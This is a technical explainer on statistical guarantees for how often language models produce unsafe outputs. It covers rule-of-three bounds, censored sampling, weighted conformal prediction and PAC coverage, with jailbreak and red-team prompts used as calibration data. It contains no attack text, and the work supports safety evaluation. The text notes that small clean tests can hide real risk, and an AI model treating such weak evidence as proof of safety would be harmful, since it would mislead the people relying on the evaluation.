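# Statistical guarantees for unsafe-event rates estimated from censored and importance-weighted samples

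## Unsafe-event rates, censored runs and what a guarantee promises

An unsafe-event rate is the probability that an AI system does something unsafe on a single attempt. An attempt may be one answer from a chatbot or one full run of an agent, and unsafe events include producing toxic text, leaking personal data or giving working instructions for a poison. Developers estimate these rates before release by running the system many times and labelling the results. The estimates are hard to trust for two reasons. Unsafe events are rare in a well-trained system, so most runs end before one occurs; statisticians call such runs censored. Evaluators also oversample cases where they expect trouble, so they have to reweight the results to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

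Statisticians worked on both problems long before language models existed. Survival analysis developed around medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, and importance sampling corrects for samples drawn from the wrong distribution. Conformal prediction, a more recent family of methods, turns the output of any predictive model into a bound with a stated chance of being right. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) combines survival analysis and conformal prediction to put a lower bound on how many times someone can submit the same prompt to a language model before it gives an unsafe answer.

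### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An audit function is the classifier, model or person that labels each output safe or unsafe. For a fixed model, sampling settings and audit function, p(x) is the probability that one generation from prompt x is unsafe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability of a query. They find that many queries, including jailbreak attempts that the model nearly always refuses, have a small but non-zero elicitation probability.

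The population rate, p̄, is the average of p(x) over a stated population of prompts. A headline result such as "7.5% of responses were unsafe" estimates p̄ only for the benchmark's prompts.

If k generations from a prompt are independent and each has the same probability p of being unsafe, all k are safe with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one unsafe output is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.001, that chance is 9.5% after 100 generations and 63% after 1,000.

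The last quantity is the time to first unsafe output, T, which is the number of generations from a prompt up to and including the first one that the audit function labels unsafe. Under the same independence assumption, T has a geometric distribution. The first failure occurs on generation t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, and the average wait is 1/p. For a single prompt, p and the distribution of T therefore carry the same information. This is no longer true when generations depend on each other. If an attacker rewrites a jailbreak after every refusal, there is no single p(x), but T is still the number of attempts up to and including the first that works. Davidov and colleagues chose T partly for this reason.

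Confusion arises when prompts have different failure rates, because the chance of seeing a failure then depends on whether the generations share a prompt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one prompt in ten always fails and the other nine never do, so that p̄ = 0.1. Ten generations from ten fresh prompts produce at least one failure 65% of the time, but ten generations from one randomly chosen prompt do so only 10% of the time, because repeating a prompt that never fails cannot produce a failure.

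Real prompts are less extreme, but they do differ a great deal. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely moved, from 7.50% to 7.54%. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Had every prompt carried the same 7.5% rate, five generations would have exposed about 1,840 prompts, and 150 would have exposed practically all of them. (The counts are somewhat soft. The automatic judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 checked responses, and each wrong "unsafe" label can add a prompt to the longer list.)

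### What a clean test is worth

Suppose an evaluator makes n independent runs and every one is safe. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If it were p, a clean sheet would turn up with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value U at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above U, all n runs would be free of unsafe events less than 5% of the time. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, U is about 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 runs with no unsafe events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs, and a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million.

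Three million runs is also an optimistic figure, because it is enough only if no run produces an unsafe output. A model whose true rate is exactly one in a million would average three unsafe outputs over that many runs. Even a model with a rate ten times lower, one in ten million, has only a 74% chance of producing none.

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, gives another example of the weakness of small tests. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful results, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. Careful reports therefore avoid giving a failure rate of zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very small failure probabilities of language models, reports an interval from 0 to 5.3 in a million for cases with no observed failures.

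*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) lists the conditions for this bound in a similar audit of a text detector's false alarms. The evaluator must fix n before seeing any outcomes. The runs must be independent, and shared authorship or a common prompt ancestry can make them dependent. The 95% is how often the bound would hold over repeated audits, not the probability that this particular model's rate lies below U.

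What U bounds also depends on how the prompts were chosen. If every run uses a fresh prompt from the population, U bounds p̄. If all n runs use one prompt, U bounds only p(x) for that prompt. A claim that covers every prompt in a set at once needs a looser bound. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) consider M separate rates with n trials of each. They start from the bound ln(M/α)/n, which covers all the rates whose events have not appeared, with probability at least 1 − α. For 5,694 prompts at 95%, the numerator is 11.6, compared with 3.0 for a single prompt. After 150 clean generations each, an evaluator could claim at most that all the clean prompts have rates below 7.8%. Colombi and colleagues warn that setting M to the number of prompts that happened to come back clean, which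 would give a smaller bound, reduces coverage.

### Runs that stop before anything happens

The censoring time C is the number of generations after which the evaluator stops sampling from a prompt, even if nothing unsafe has appeared. The evaluator records C and the smaller of T and C.

Dropping the clean prompts and analyzing only the failures greatly overestimates the unsafe-event rate. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.001 and sampling stops at 100 generations. About 9.5% of prompts show an unsafe output. Among those, the average time to failure is about 50 generations, because a failure within the first 100 is almost equally likely to occur at any of them. The estimated rate is then 1/50, or 0.02, which is twenty times too high. Keeping the clean prompts but treating them as failures at generation 100 raises the average to about 95 and lowers the estimated rate to about 0.01, which is still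 ten times too high.

When prompts are identical, dividing the number of failures by the total number of generations corrects the estimate. Each prompt contributes an average of 0.095 failures and 95 generations, which gives the correct rate of 0.001. This correction fails when prompts differ. If a tenth of prompts always fail and the rest are harmless, each bad prompt stops after one generation while each harmless one runs for the full hundred. The ratio is then about 0.0011, although the true population rate is 0.1. An evaluator who wants to estimate p̄ would do better to count only the first generation from each prompt, or to keep sampling past the first failure.

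So the direction of the error depends on the mistake and on the mix of prompts, and no single correction factor can fix it in every case. This is one reason methods that assume nothing about how risk is distributed across prompts are appealing.

### Split conformal calibration

A lower predictive bound, L(x), is a number that T should reach or exceed with a stated probability, usually written 1 − α. Split conformal prediction builds one from any model that predicts T from the prompt. It trains the model on one portion of the data and corrects it using a second portion, called the calibration set.

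Suppose, unrealistically, that an evaluator sampled each of nine calibration prompts until it failed. The evaluator scores each prompt by dividing the predicted time by the actual time, so a score of 4 means that the failure came in a quarter of the predicted time. Say the nine scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.0. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a rule for 90% coverage (α = 0.1) in which the evaluator sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which holds the largest score, 4.0. The evaluator divides every future prediction by 4.0, so a new prompt with a predicted time of 800 generations gets a bound of 200.

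The bound fails only if the new prompt's score is above 4.0, which would make it the largest of the ten scores. If all orderings of the ten are equally likely, this happens at most one time in ten. The argument does not require a good predictor. A bad predictor produces some very large scores, and dividing by them makes the bounds so low that they are valid but uninformative. A very small calibration set also makes the bound uninformative. With eight prompts, the rule calls for the ninth score, which does not exist, so the only valid bound is the trivial one.

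The condition about orderings, called exchangeability, holds if shuffling the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Calibration prompts from a red team are not exchangeable with test prompts from ordinary users, so in that case the evaluator has to replace the plain ranking with weighted quantiles.

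Censoring makes the procedure fail at an earlier step, because a prompt with no unsafe event up to its limit has no known T and therefore no score. Filling in the missing scores requires two assumptions.

The usual assumption in survival analysis is conditionally independent censoring, which means that, given the prompt, the censoring time is independent of the time to the first unsafe output. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, give the example of a clinical trial at several sites, where the length of follow-up depends on the site. The assumption becomes plausible once the analyst includes the site among the patient's recorded characteristics. For language models, an evaluator can satisfy it by choosing each limit from the prompt's text before sampling begins. Halting at the first unsafe output does not violate the assumption, because C is the planned limit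 and halting early does not change it. Raising the limit because the early answers looked borderline violates the assumption, and Davidov and colleagues explicitly rule that out.

The estimate also requires overlap, which means that every kind of prompt that matters for the target must have some chance, bounded away from zero, of a run long enough to be informative. If the evaluator always cuts off long prompts at ten generations, the data contain no information about generation 100 for those prompts, and reweighting can't supply it. If overlap barely holds, the estimate is valid but noisy, because a prompt with a one-in-fifty chance of a long run must be weighted to represent fifty like it when it gets one.

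### What each guarantee averages over

"90% coverage" can mean several things, depending on which sources of chance the probability includes.

| Guarantee | Statement | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | T ≥ L(X) with probability at least 1 − α | Calibration data and new prompt together |
| PAC | With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration data yield a bound with coverage of at least 1 − α | Calibration data for δ, new prompts for α |
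| Conditional | T ≥ L(x) with probability at least 1 − α, for every prompt x | Calibration data and the model's outputs on that one prompt |
| Anytime-valid | The bound holds at all sample sizes at once, with probability at least 1 − α | The whole sequence of data, however long |

The nine-prompt calculation above gives a marginal guarantee. Across many evaluators, each with nine calibration prompts and one new prompt, the bound would hold for at least 90%. An individual evaluator has one calibration set, whose true coverage is fixed but unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with no tied scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets. For nine prompts at 90%, the chance that true coverage is below 80% is 0.8^9, or about 13%. With 999 calibration prompts, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about one percentage point.

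A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee deals with this by setting a separate limit, δ, on the chance of an unlucky calibration set. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace the idea to the tolerance limits of Wilks and Wald in the 1940s. They also cite a bound due to Vovk: with probability at least 1 − δ, split conformal's error rate exceeds α by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the size of the calibration set. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this excess is at most 3.9 percentage points, so an evaluator who wants 90% coverage with 95% confidence can set the target at 93.9%. This is cautious, since the Beta distribution shows that a margin under two points would be enough. Both results need independent draws, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability.

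The distinction matters because a marginal guarantee can hold even if a method fails completely on some calibration sets. Bian and Barber describe a method with exactly 90% marginal coverage that covers every new case for 90% of calibration sets and none for the other 10%. Split conformal prediction cannot come close to this behaviour, but they prove that full conformal prediction, a variant that reuses the training data for calibration, can do so with a sufficiently pathological predictor.

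When features vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual prompt without further assumptions, though most people who read "90%" next to a prompt probably take it that way. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method with this conditional coverage under every possible distribution must include each possible outcome, however implausible, at least 1 − α of the time. For T, such a method would have to return the useless bound of 1 at least 90% of the time. With a modest number of groups, such as ten topics, an evaluator can calibrate within each one, provided each holds enough prompts. The bound of Davidov and colleagues is not calibrated this way, and they caution against selecting prompts with especially low or high bounds and expecting 90% coverage among those.

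The zero-event bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who watches the results and uses them to decide when to stop needs an anytime-valid bound, which holds under optional stopping.

### Reading a rate off a time bound

Suppose calibration produces the same bound for every prompt, 101 generations at 90% coverage. A new prompt then gets through its first 100 generations safely with probability at least 0.9. Turning this into a bound on the unsafe-event rate per generation, p, requires further assumptions. If all prompts have the same p and generations are independent, then (1 − p)^100 ≥ 0.9, which gives p ≤ 0.00105.

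In the earlier population, a tenth of prompts always fail and the rest never do. It meets the same bound exactly, because 90% of prompts get past generation 100, but its average rate is 0.1, about 95 times higher. Without an assumption about the mix, the bound implies only that the first generation is safe at least 90% of the time, so p̄ is at most 0.1. A longer time bound at the same coverage level would not lower this limit, since this population also meets a bound of a million generations at 90% coverage. The evaluator can lower it only by raising the coverage level.

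The conversion works far better in the other direction, from a population rate to a bound. When generations are independent given the prompt, the average of (1 − p(x))^100 over prompts is at least (1 − p̄)^100, because the function is convex. A population rate of 0.00105 or less therefore implies the bound of 101 at 90% coverage, however unevenly the risk is spread across prompts.

Which quantity to certify depends on how people will use the model. A developer deciding how often a user may regenerate the same answer can use the time bound directly. A service that answers millions of different prompts once each needs p̄, because with 90% coverage on T, one answer in ten could still be unsafe.

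## Reweighting calibration data from a different distribution

Red-team prompts and ordinary users' prompts are not exchangeable, so the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction fails when an evaluator calibrates on one kind and needs bounds for the other. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) repairs the argument by weighting the calibration scores. Covariate shift means that the two sources have different input distributions, but the outcome for any given input has the same distribution in both.

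This condition is easier to accept in language model evaluation than in most other applications. If the model, sampling settings and audit function stay the same, the distribution of T for a given prompt text does not depend on who wrote the prompt. Computing weights from a summary of the prompt, such as its topic, requires the stronger assumption that prompts on the same topic are alike in both sources.

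### Weighting the scores

The importance weight w(x) is the probability of prompt x under the target distribution divided by its probability under the calibration distribution. Suppose jailbreak attempts make up half of the calibration prompts but only a tenth of deployment prompts. A jailbreak attempt then has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and an ordinary prompt has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Any factor shared by all the weights cancels in the next step, so the evaluator can use 1 and 9 instead.

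Take 100 calibration prompts, 50 of each kind, and suppose for now that the evaluator knows T for all of them. As before, each score is the predicted time divided by the actual time. When a new ordinary prompt arrives, the evaluator adds its weight to the others, for a total of 50 + 450 + 9 = 509, and divides each prompt's weight by this total to get the share for its score. The new prompt's share, 9/509 or 1.8%, goes to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown and could be larger than all the rest. The evaluator then adds up the shares from the smallest score upwards until they reach 90%, and divides the new prediction by the score where this happens.

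Suppose, as an extreme case, that every jailbreak scores higher than every ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompts contribute 450 towards the required 0.9 × 509 = 458.1, so the evaluator stops at the ninth jailbreak, which is the 59th score overall. Without weights, the evaluator would have used the 91st score and set the bounds lower than a deployment with few jailbreaks requires.

If the new prompt is a jailbreak, the total is 501 and the evaluator stops at the 51st score. The other 49 jailbreak scores are all larger, so the bound would fail for nearly every jailbreak. Overall coverage is still about 90% because jailbreaks make up only a tenth of deployment. An evaluator who wants reliable bounds for jailbreaks has to make jailbreaks the target distribution.

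### Why the coverage is exact

The proof relies on a property that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. If we pooled the n calibration points with the new point without recording which was new, and all of them came from one distribution, each would be the new one with probability 1/(n + 1).

Under covariate shift, let p be the probability density of a calibration point, meaning a prompt together with its outcome, and q the density of a target point. Because the outcome given the prompt has the same distribution in both sources, q equals w(x) times p. If point i is the new one, the joint density is q at point i multiplied by p at all the others. This equals w(xᵢ) multiplied by p at all n + 1 points. The second factor is the same whichever point is new, so it cancels, and the probability that point i is the new one is

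w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it falls at or below their weighted 90% quantile at least 90% of the time. Computing the quantile with infinity in place of the unknown new score does not change whether that score exceeds the quantile. Averaging over all possible collections of points gives marginal coverage of at least 90% for any sample size and any predictor.

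The target distribution must be fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this standard case from one where the test distribution depends on the calibration results, as when early failures determine which prompts an evaluator tries next.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from aerofoils, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90%. When they shifted the test inputs, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

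### When no finite bound exists

Suppose 99 calibration prompts each have weight 1 and a new prompt has weight 12. The new prompt then has 12/111, or 10.8%, of the total weight. The calibration scores have the remaining 89.2%, which is less than 90%, so the 90% quantile is infinite. Dividing the predicted time by infinity gives zero, which leaves only the trivial bound of one generation.

A finite bound exists only if the new prompt's weight is at most α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. Here that limit is 99/9 = 11. The evaluator would need 108 calibration prompts of weight 1 to give this prompt a finite bound. Prompts with large weights are common in the target and rare in the calibration data, so the method gives no information about the prompts with the least calibration evidence.

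These trivial bounds always hold, and they count towards the 90%. If half of the target prompts received one, coverage among the rest could be as low as 80% with overall coverage still at 90%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of trivial bounds alongside coverage. Coverage can also be much higher than 90%. With equal weights and no tied scores it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), but Tibshirani and colleagues note that no useful upper limit seems possible for general weights, because a single point can hold a large share of the total weight.

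### Estimated weights

An evaluator who draws prompts from a known pool with chosen probabilities knows the weights exactly, but one who has a set of red-team prompts and a log of user prompts has to estimate them. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sources. If the classifier gives prompt x a probability p̂(x) of coming from the target distribution, the estimated weight ŵ(x) is p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)), up to a constant.

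In the aerofoil experiment, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave average coverage of 91.0%. The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the shift matched the form of the logistic model exactly. Even so, the random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Red-team prompts often look nothing like ordinary ones, so a good text classifier is likely to produce such extreme probabilities more often.

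The standard limit on the damage comes from Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. As Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, restates it, wrong weights reduce marginal coverage by at most

½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is over calibration prompts. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, coverage falls by at most five percentage points.

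This formula is correct only if the estimated weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, as the true weights do. Suppose the two distributions are identical, so every true weight is 1, but the estimate is 0 for one prompt in ten and 1 for the others. Without rescaling, the formula gives a loss of at most 5 points. But if the prompts with estimated weight 0 have the highest scores, coverage approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% as the calibration set grows, 9 points below the 90% target. Dividing the estimated weights by their average of 0.9 raises the limit to 10 points, which is above the actual loss. Pournaderi also gives a version for weights that have not been rescaled, which drops the factor of ½.

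Two papers on censored data have versions of the same result. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, include the rescaling constant explicitly in their bound. Candès and colleagues state that coverage approaches 1 − α as the sample grows if E|1/ĉ(X) − 1/c(X)| goes to zero, where c(x) is the probability that the censoring time for prompt x reaches a chosen threshold and ĉ(x) is its estimate. Their method can also work with poor weights if the model of T is accurate.

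An evaluator cannot calculate the coverage loss from the calibration data because the formula contains the true weights, which are unknown. Pournaderi points out that the same data would arise if the estimated weights were correct and the target were the distribution they imply. Unlabelled prompts from the target distribution help to estimate the weights, but bounding the remaining error requires a further assumption, such as that the weights vary smoothly. The evaluator could measure coverage directly by running the model on target prompts until it fails, but reweighting was meant to avoid those runs.

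The formula often overstates the loss of coverage, because only errors related to the scores affect coverage. If a classifier misjudges how many users write in French, but language is unrelated to the scores, coverage does not fall. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, the effect on coverage was about a tenth of the formula's limit.

### PAC guarantees by rejection sampling

Weighted conformal prediction gives only a marginal guarantee. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains a PAC guarantee by randomly discarding calibration prompts so that the rest are independent draws from the target distribution. The method keeps each prompt with probability w(x)/γ, where w(x) is the prompt's importance weight and γ is the largest value a weight can take. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial calculation, to choose the tightest bound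 whose error rate is at most α with confidence 1 − δ.

This procedure needs stronger assumptions than the marginal one. Calibration prompts must be independent, and the evaluator must know the weight cap. Weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, works even with unbounded weights.

It also needs more data than the marginal method. On average, only n/γ of the n calibration prompts are kept. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs to keep at least 29, since 0.9^29 is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. With a cap of γ = 12, that takes about 348 calibration prompts on average. The marginal method needs about 108 to give a finite bound for a prompt at the cap, assuming that the calibration weights average 1.

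Because the selection is random, two evaluators with the same data can get different bounds, although δ includes this source of error. An evaluator can avoid the randomness with a simpler method, calibrating without weights at an error rate of α/γ, because an event's probability under the target is at most γ times its probability under the calibration distribution. With the same cap, this takes 358 prompts, and the bounds are usually far too conservative.

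Park and colleagues also handle uncertain weights. Given an interval for each weight, they choose a bound that holds for every combination of weights within the intervals. This avoids the unknown coverage loss from using a single estimate of each weight, but it makes the bounds on T lower. The chance that some interval misses its true weight adds to δ.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. A common summary of this cost is the effective sample size,

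n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are the same. For the 50 jailbreaks of weight 1 and 50 ordinary prompts of weight 9, it is 500²/4,100, or about 61. In the aerofoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues ran unweighted conformal prediction on n_eff points with no shift, and the spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method. They nevertheless call the formula a heuristic.

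An example from Pournaderi shows why the effective sample size cannot serve as a guarantee. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the target, and the two distributions otherwise agree. Points in the subgroup have weight 21, and all others have weight 0.99. A calibration set of 1,000 points has a 61% chance of containing none from the subgroup. All the observed weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the data include no points from about 1% of the target.

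The formula also does not use the scores. In this example, an average calibration set of 1,000 points has an effective size of about 830. Pournaderi proves that this effective size correctly describes the variability of coverage in large samples if the weights are unrelated to the scores. If the subgroup also has the highest scores, the variance for 95% coverage is about four times as large, as if there were only 200 points. This case matters for safety evaluation because a rare kind of prompt may well be the one most likely to produce unsafe output.

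Nor does the effective sample size reveal bias. An evaluator who wrongly gives every prompt the same weight gets the best possible value.

### Sharper bounds for one calibration set

Evaluators can also get a PAC guarantee without discarding data, by running the weighted quantile at a slightly higher coverage level. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, proved the first bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds α by no more than

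(√(2γ ln(4/δ)) + 2C) × √(γ/n).

The constant C is unknown, so the formula gives the rate of improvement with n but no number an evaluator could use.

Pournaderi removes the unknown constant with a shorter argument. If coverage is too low by more than some margin, the chosen score must lie below a fixed quantile of the target's scores. That can happen only if one average of independent, bounded terms strays far from its mean, and standard inequalities limit the probability of that. The simplest version limits the excess error to

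γ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A second version takes into account that errors are rare when α is small. With a = 4γ ln(1/δ)/(3n), the limit is

a + √(a² + 2γα(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/n).

A third version replaces the weight cap in the main term with an average. Let A be the average weight in the fraction α of the target where the weights are largest, and K² the average squared weight in the calibration distribution. For large n, the limit is approximately

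√(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n), where σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)αA.

In the subgroup example, with α = 0.05, the cap is 21 but A is 5.2, because the subgroup makes up a fifth of that 5%. For 20,000 calibration points and δ = 0.05, the three limits are 18.2, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. With the 0.9-point limit, an evaluator can get 95% coverage with 95% confidence by running the weighted quantile at 95.9%. Rejection sampling would keep only about 950 of the 20,000 points.

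Rejection sampling does better when much of the target has weights near the cap, because its binomial calculation is exact and the inequalities are loose. Pournaderi compares the main terms and finds that, for small α and δ = 0.05, the weighted quantile is tighter if A is below roughly 0.45γ. In simulations with 2,000 calibration points, the weighted quantile without a margin had too little coverage for about half of the calibration sets, while every method with a PAC guarantee had too little coverage for no more than the allowed 5%.

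The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that picks a single score threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by at least √(K²α(1 − α)/n)/(4√2) with probability at least one in four, once n is large enough. In the subgroup example this lower bound is only 0.03 points, far below the 0.9-point limit, so there may be room for better constants, but both quantities shrink at the same rate.

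These margins require a true cap on the weights, not just the largest weight in a sample. The third version also requires K² and A, which an evaluator can estimate from unlabelled calibration prompts with some loss of precision.

All of these results assume a calibration size chosen in advance. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, provide an anytime-valid margin, again with known weights. The evaluator picks the threshold so that the weighted number of errors, divided by n, is at most α minus

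(1 − average weight) + 1.44 √(V h)/n.

Here V is the larger of the sum of the squared weights and a constant v₀, which the evaluator must choose before seeing any data, and h is 2 ln(log₂(V/v₀) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)). In the subgroup example, with 20,000 points and v₀ = 1,000, the second term is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a fixed sample size. Part of the difference comes from allowing the evaluator to stop at any time. The rest arises because V includes the squared weights of all points, whereas the fixed-size margin is smaller when errors are rare. Hultberg and colleagues leave the case of incorrect weights open.

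## Conformal bounds when the event time is censored

Weighted conformal prediction needs a score for every calibration prompt, and censored prompts have none. The usual remedy is to calibrate on the prompts with long enough follow-up and weight them to represent the others. The method depends on what information the data contain about censoring.

### Known and hidden censoring times

Under Type I censoring, the evaluator knows the censoring time C for every prompt, including prompts that produce an unsafe output before C. A generation limit chosen in advance produces this kind of data. If the limit is 500 and the first unsafe output comes at generation 30, the evaluator still knows that C is 500.

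Under general right-censoring, the data contain only the earlier of the event time T and the censoring time C, and a label for which one it is. Si and Qiu (2025) give the example of patients who drop out of a study in *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data*. Logs of ordinary chatbot use have the same form. If a user regenerates an answer until something unsafe appears at generation 30, nobody knows when that user would have given up. A planned evaluation can also produce such data if runs sometimes crash, because a prompt that gave an unsafe output before any crash has no recorded crash time.

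A simple method for both kinds of data is to apply ordinary split conformal prediction with the observed time, min(T, C), as the outcome. The observed time never exceeds T, so a valid lower bound on it is also a valid lower bound on T.

A lower bound on min(T, C) can be far too low as a bound on T. Candès and colleagues work out a case where T and C are independent and exponentially distributed. If censoring happens at nine times the rate of the event, so that 90% of cases are censored, the best 90% lower bound on min(T, C) is a tenth of the best 90% lower bound on T. For prompts that fail once per thousand generations on average, the bound would be about 10 generations instead of 105.

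Candès and colleagues also prove that conditionally independent censoring alone does not allow anything better than a bound on the censored time min(T, C). If a method covers T with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution that satisfies this assumption, then, under mild conditions on the variables, its bound also covers min(T, C) with probability at least 1 − α. To get a higher bound, the evaluator has to know or estimate something more, and the censoring probabilities are usually the easiest to learn.

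### A fixed cutoff

The method of Candès and colleagues picks a cutoff c₀ and keeps only the calibration prompts whose limit C is at least c₀. The evaluator knows min(T, c₀) for each of these prompts, since it equals T if the unsafe event occurred before c₀ and c₀ otherwise. The method then computes a lower bound on min(T, c₀), which is also a lower bound on T.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 calibration prompts, half short and half long. To save computing, the evaluator gives a limit of 500 generations to a random 80% of the short prompts and 20% of the long ones, and a limit of 60 to the rest. Keeping only the prompts with a limit of at least 500 leaves 400 short prompts and 100 long ones. Suppose also that 2% of short prompts and 18% of long prompts fail within 100 generations. The rate in the full population is then 10%, so a bound of 101 for every prompt has exactly 90% coverage. Among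 the kept prompts, only 8 + 18 = 26 out of 500 fail within 100 generations, or 5.2%.

The evaluator corrects this by weighting each kept prompt by 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X), where P(C ≥ c₀ | X) is the probability that a prompt like it gets a limit of at least c₀. Short prompts get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and long prompts get 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted failure rate is (8 × 1.25 + 18 × 5)/1,000, which is 10% again.

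The correction works because keeping only prompts with long limits changes the mix of prompts but not the distribution of min(T, c₀) given the prompt. That distribution stays the same because C and T are independent given the prompt. This is covariate shift, so the evaluator can use the weighted quantile as before. The evaluator must cut off all times at c₀, because if some kept prompts had limits of 500 and others 2,000, the raw observed times would depend on the limits, and weights based on the prompt alone could not correct for that.

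Candès and colleagues usually score a case by taking q̂(x), a predicted quantile of min(T, c₀), and subtracting the actual value of min(T, c₀). The bound is the smaller of q̂(x) − η and c₀, where η is the weighted 90% quantile of the scores.

No bound can therefore exceed c₀. An application to 14,861 people with COVID-19 in the UK Biobank, 484 of whom died, used a c₀ of 14 days and a coverage target of 99%. The lower bound on survival time could not exceed 14 days, even for the healthiest patients.

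The type of guarantee depends on how the evaluator gets the weights. If C is independent of both the prompt and T, every weight is 1, and marginal coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size. This needs only independent draws and a cutoff chosen without looking at the calibration data. In the simplest example, every prompt has the same fixed limit, and the evaluator sets c₀ to that limit and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on min(T, c₀). If limits vary with the prompt in a way the evaluator knows exactly, the true weights give the same finite-sample guarantee, but estimated weights give only an asymptotic one.

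Raising the cutoff c₀ allows a higher bound but leaves fewer prompts, some with very large weights. To choose c₀, Candès and colleagues hold out a quarter of the training data, try several cutoffs, and take the one that gives the highest average bound. They also point out that a low enough cutoff always restores overlap, a remedy that is not available in most causal studies.

The comparison used 200 simulated datasets for each of four designs, with 3,000 training cases and a 90% coverage target. The Cox model (the standard regression for survival times) and several other conventional methods fell short of 90% in most designs. Split conformal prediction on min(T, C) covered far more than 90%, with bounds close to zero. The fixed-cutoff method came close to 90% in all four designs.

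### Cutoffs that vary with the prompt

A single cutoff wastes data when limits differ a lot between prompts. In the example above, a cutoff of 500 discards 400 of the 500 long prompts, and a cutoff of 60 limits every short prompt's bound to at most 60. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving each prompt its own cutoff, equal to the bound the evaluator is considering for it.

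To check whether a proposed bound of 56 fails for a prompt, the evaluator needs to follow that prompt for only 56 generations. Suppose failures keep arriving at the same pace, so about 10% of long prompts fail before generation 56 and about 10% of short prompts fail before generation 500. If the proposed bounds are 56 for long prompts and 500 for short ones, all 500 long prompts are usable with weight 1, and 400 short prompts with weight 1.25. The weighted failure rate is (50 × 1 + 40 × 1.25)/1,000 = 10%. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the same bounds under a fixed cutoff of 500.

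In general, the method begins with a model that predicts every quantile of T from the prompt. Let f_a(x) be the predicted a-quantile for prompt x, which rises with a. For each level a, the evaluator estimates how often T would fall below f_a(X):

α̂(a) = (total weight of prompts with T < f_a(X) ≤ C) / (total weight of prompts with f_a(X) ≤ C).

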